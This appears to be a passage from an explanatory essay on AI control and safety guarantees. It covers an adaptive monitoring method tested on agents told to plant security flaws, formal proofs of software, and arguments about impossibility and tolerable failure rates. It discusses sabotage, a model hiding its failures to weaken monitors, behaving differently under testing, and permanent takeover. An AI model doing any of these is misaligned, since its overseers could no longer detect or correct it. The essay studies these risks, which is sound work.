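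Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough solution was the fallback, and ten copies of a weaker model reviewed all three.

| Target failure rate | Flawed solutions used | Problems solved |
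|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the benefit was small. With a 5 percent target, the system solved seven more problems than the fallback alone and let through 15 planted flaws. Using the most thorough solution for a random 9 percent of the problems, and the fallback for the rest, would have let through the same share of flaws and solved about 13.5 percent of the problems. The reviewers therefore added less than one percentage point to the share solved. Most of the control came from finding out afterwards which solutions were flawed. However, a random rule would have needed the right percentage in advance and could not have adapted if sabotage became more common.

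Results were better in a text adventure game where players can get ahead by lying or stealing. With a 15 percent target, the agent earned about as much reward as an unrestricted one, while its rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent.

The guarantee mainly requires that the fallback be harmless and that the system learn whether each action failed. Overman and Bayati show that random noise and limited delays in this feedback do little damage. But the method counts an undiscovered failure as a success and becomes less cautious. If overseers discover only half of the failures, a 5 percent target can mean a true failure rate of 10 percent. A model that hides its failures well could drive *λ* down until the overseers' scores hardly matter.

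Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that a long-run rate is a poor tool for extremely rare catastrophes. The method learns by allowing some failures, which is acceptable only if people can recover from each one.

### Exact proofs about particular programs

Developers can sometimes still get certainty by narrowing what they try to prove. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether every program behaves in a given way, but it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program does.

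Suppose a program stores ten prices and displays whichever one the user asks for. A request for the eleventh would make it read memory outside the list. If the program first checks that the number is between 1 and 10, a short argument shows that no request can cause this, because the program reads a price only when the number is in range.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

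EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs about 239 test programs, each of which feeds input to part of a library. The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and real hardware might behave differently.

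This approach doesn't require anyone to trust Claude. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), so overseers need the checker to be certain of a result they could never verify by reading.

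These proofs also show how designers can verify programs despite Rice's theorem. A search for a proof may fail, but the programmers can then look for a bug, rewrite the code to make it easier to verify, or leave that program out. An algorithm that had to give a verdict on every program could do none of these things.

Honesty is much harder to prove because nobody can yet define it in a form that a proof checker can use. Engineers can define what it means for a program to read outside a list, because that depends only on the state of the machine, which they can describe exactly. To state formally that an answer matches the model's beliefs, someone would have to specify which calculations among billions of numbers amount to considering something probable, and which of those concern the diamond. To state formally that the answer is true, they would have to describe the vault, the thief and everything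 else that could affect the diamond.

Developers could prove a substitute, such as that a model never answers "safe" when a certain probe reads "stolen". Even a flawless proof of this would be only as useful as the probe. The software proofs have a milder version of the same limit, because a program proven never to crash may still give wrong answers.

### Reading the proofs as a verdict

Some people conclude that nobody should build general AI systems more capable than people. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of theorems and conjectures that bear on the question in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They found that complete guarantees of safety are impossible, because logical systems have limits of the kind that Gödel and Turing discovered, and because AI systems operate in a physical world whose basic laws we don't fully know. A proof about a program always depends on a description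 of the world that may be wrong.

The survey doesn't recommend giving up. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that probabilistic guarantees are attainable and ask, "how much is enough?" They also found weaknesses in some of the results they collected. For example, Yampolskiy's proof that people can't control a superior intelligence covers only explicit control, in which the system carries out commands literally. They point out that the proof would also apply to controlling any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to self-control. People still manage to work with one another, so the lack of perfect control can't by itself show that a system is too dangerous to build.

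Opponents of building general AI have a further argument that doesn't depend on perfection. To stay safe, a system would have to keep observing its effects on the world, predicting where they lead and correcting the harmful ones. Each of these steps covers only part of what happens, and small errors can grow. If the system also maintains and replaces its own hardware, then over many generations any side effect that helps the hardware survive and spread will tend to become more common, whether or not anybody intended it. Hardware can operate at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so over decades or centuries the environment could drift out of the range that people need. On this view, giving the system good goals at the start would only delay that outcome.

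This argument addresses long-term safety, which most of the theorems don't cover, and it explains why a successful test today might prove little. But it is not yet a theorem. A controller can be good enough without tracking every effect, just as a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking individual air molecules. A proof would have to show that the control a system could achieve falls short of the control that people's survival requires, and nobody has calculated either amount. A capable system with good goals might also notice the drift and act against it. Defenders answer that the system's corrections would be subject to the same selection, which is plausible but also unproved.

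The two sides also disagree about who should have to prove what. Inventors spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines before physicists understood why none could work. Those who oppose building the system argue that AI researchers can't learn from repeated failures if the first one kills everyone, so they should establish beforehand that safe control is possible.

### Replies from people who would build

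*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, an online post, proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that nobody can guarantee alignment. It compares such a proof to a calculation that Manhattan Project physicists made to check whether an atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. If the answer had been yes, governments would have had a clear reason to secure the world's uranium and stop anyone from building a bomb.

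One commenter below the post observes that the behaviour of nearly all useful software can be proved, despite the halting problem. Designers need only one AI system that they can show to be safe. A theorem could rule this out only by establishing that no safe system can ever be proved safe. That result would be far stronger than Rice's theorem, and the commenter knew of none like it.

This reply is right about what the theorems imply, as the proofs for 123 libraries illustrate. But it depends on designers choosing their program. Programmers can rewrite a function until they can verify it, while developers of a large language model choose a training method and accept whatever network it produces. To benefit from the freedom programmers have, these developers would have to build systems whose important properties someone can state and prove, which might make the systems much less capable.

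Another reply is that no technology comes with a complete guarantee. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall or that an aircraft will never crash, yet people use both. The same commenter doubted that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop anyone who was 99.9 percent sure that a system was safe.

The analogy with igniting the atmosphere is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. A calculation that the air would ignite predicts disaster, but a theorem that nobody can be certain a system is safe is compatible with a tiny risk. Physicists can't be absolutely certain about an explosion either. One participant in the discussion also thought a proof would change little, but on the grounds that not knowing how to contain such a system is already enough reason not to start it, whether or not a solution exists.

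### How rare a failure must be, and who could measure it

People who oppose building the system have a serious answer to the comparison with bridges and aircraft. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design, so flying becomes safer. If an AI system permanently takes control away from people, nobody can correct the design afterwards. The acceptable rate for such a failure is therefore much lower, and engineers can't reach it by learning from earlier failures of that kind.

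Suppose developers release 1,000 systems, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being safe. The chance that at least one fails is 63 percent. The benefits may justify that risk if people can repair the systems' errors, but not if a single failure is permanent.

Both sides could accept all of the theorems and still disagree, because the theorems rule out a failure rate of zero but don't estimate the actual rate. They disagree about what rate is tolerable and whether anyone can show that a system meets it.

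What failure rate to tolerate is partly a question of values. People differ in how much they would risk for faster medical research, for example, and those who bear the risk may not be the ones who decide. Whether a system stays below that rate is a technical question, and it gets harder to answer as the rate falls. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, the system must not behave differently when it recognises a test, and the testers must be able to tell when it has failed. Earlier proofs and experiments give reasons to doubt each of these conditions for a capable and possibly deceptive model.

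Overman and Bayati's method doesn't help here because it adjusts only in response to observed failures. Proofs like those for the software libraries can establish a failure rate of exactly zero without any trials, but only for properties that someone can write down.

Developers can decide separately whether to allow each use of AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend keeping people involved and preserving a way to undo what a system has done. A developer could follow this by using a system only where its failures are visible and reversible, measuring its error rate there, and refusing to use it where a single error might be permanent. This rule would allow a coding assistant whose changes a team can reverse, but not a system with independent control of a power grid or a weapon. Developers would still have to judge correctly what can be undone. A team can remove flawed code in minutes, but it can't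 recover private data that someone copied while the flaw was there.
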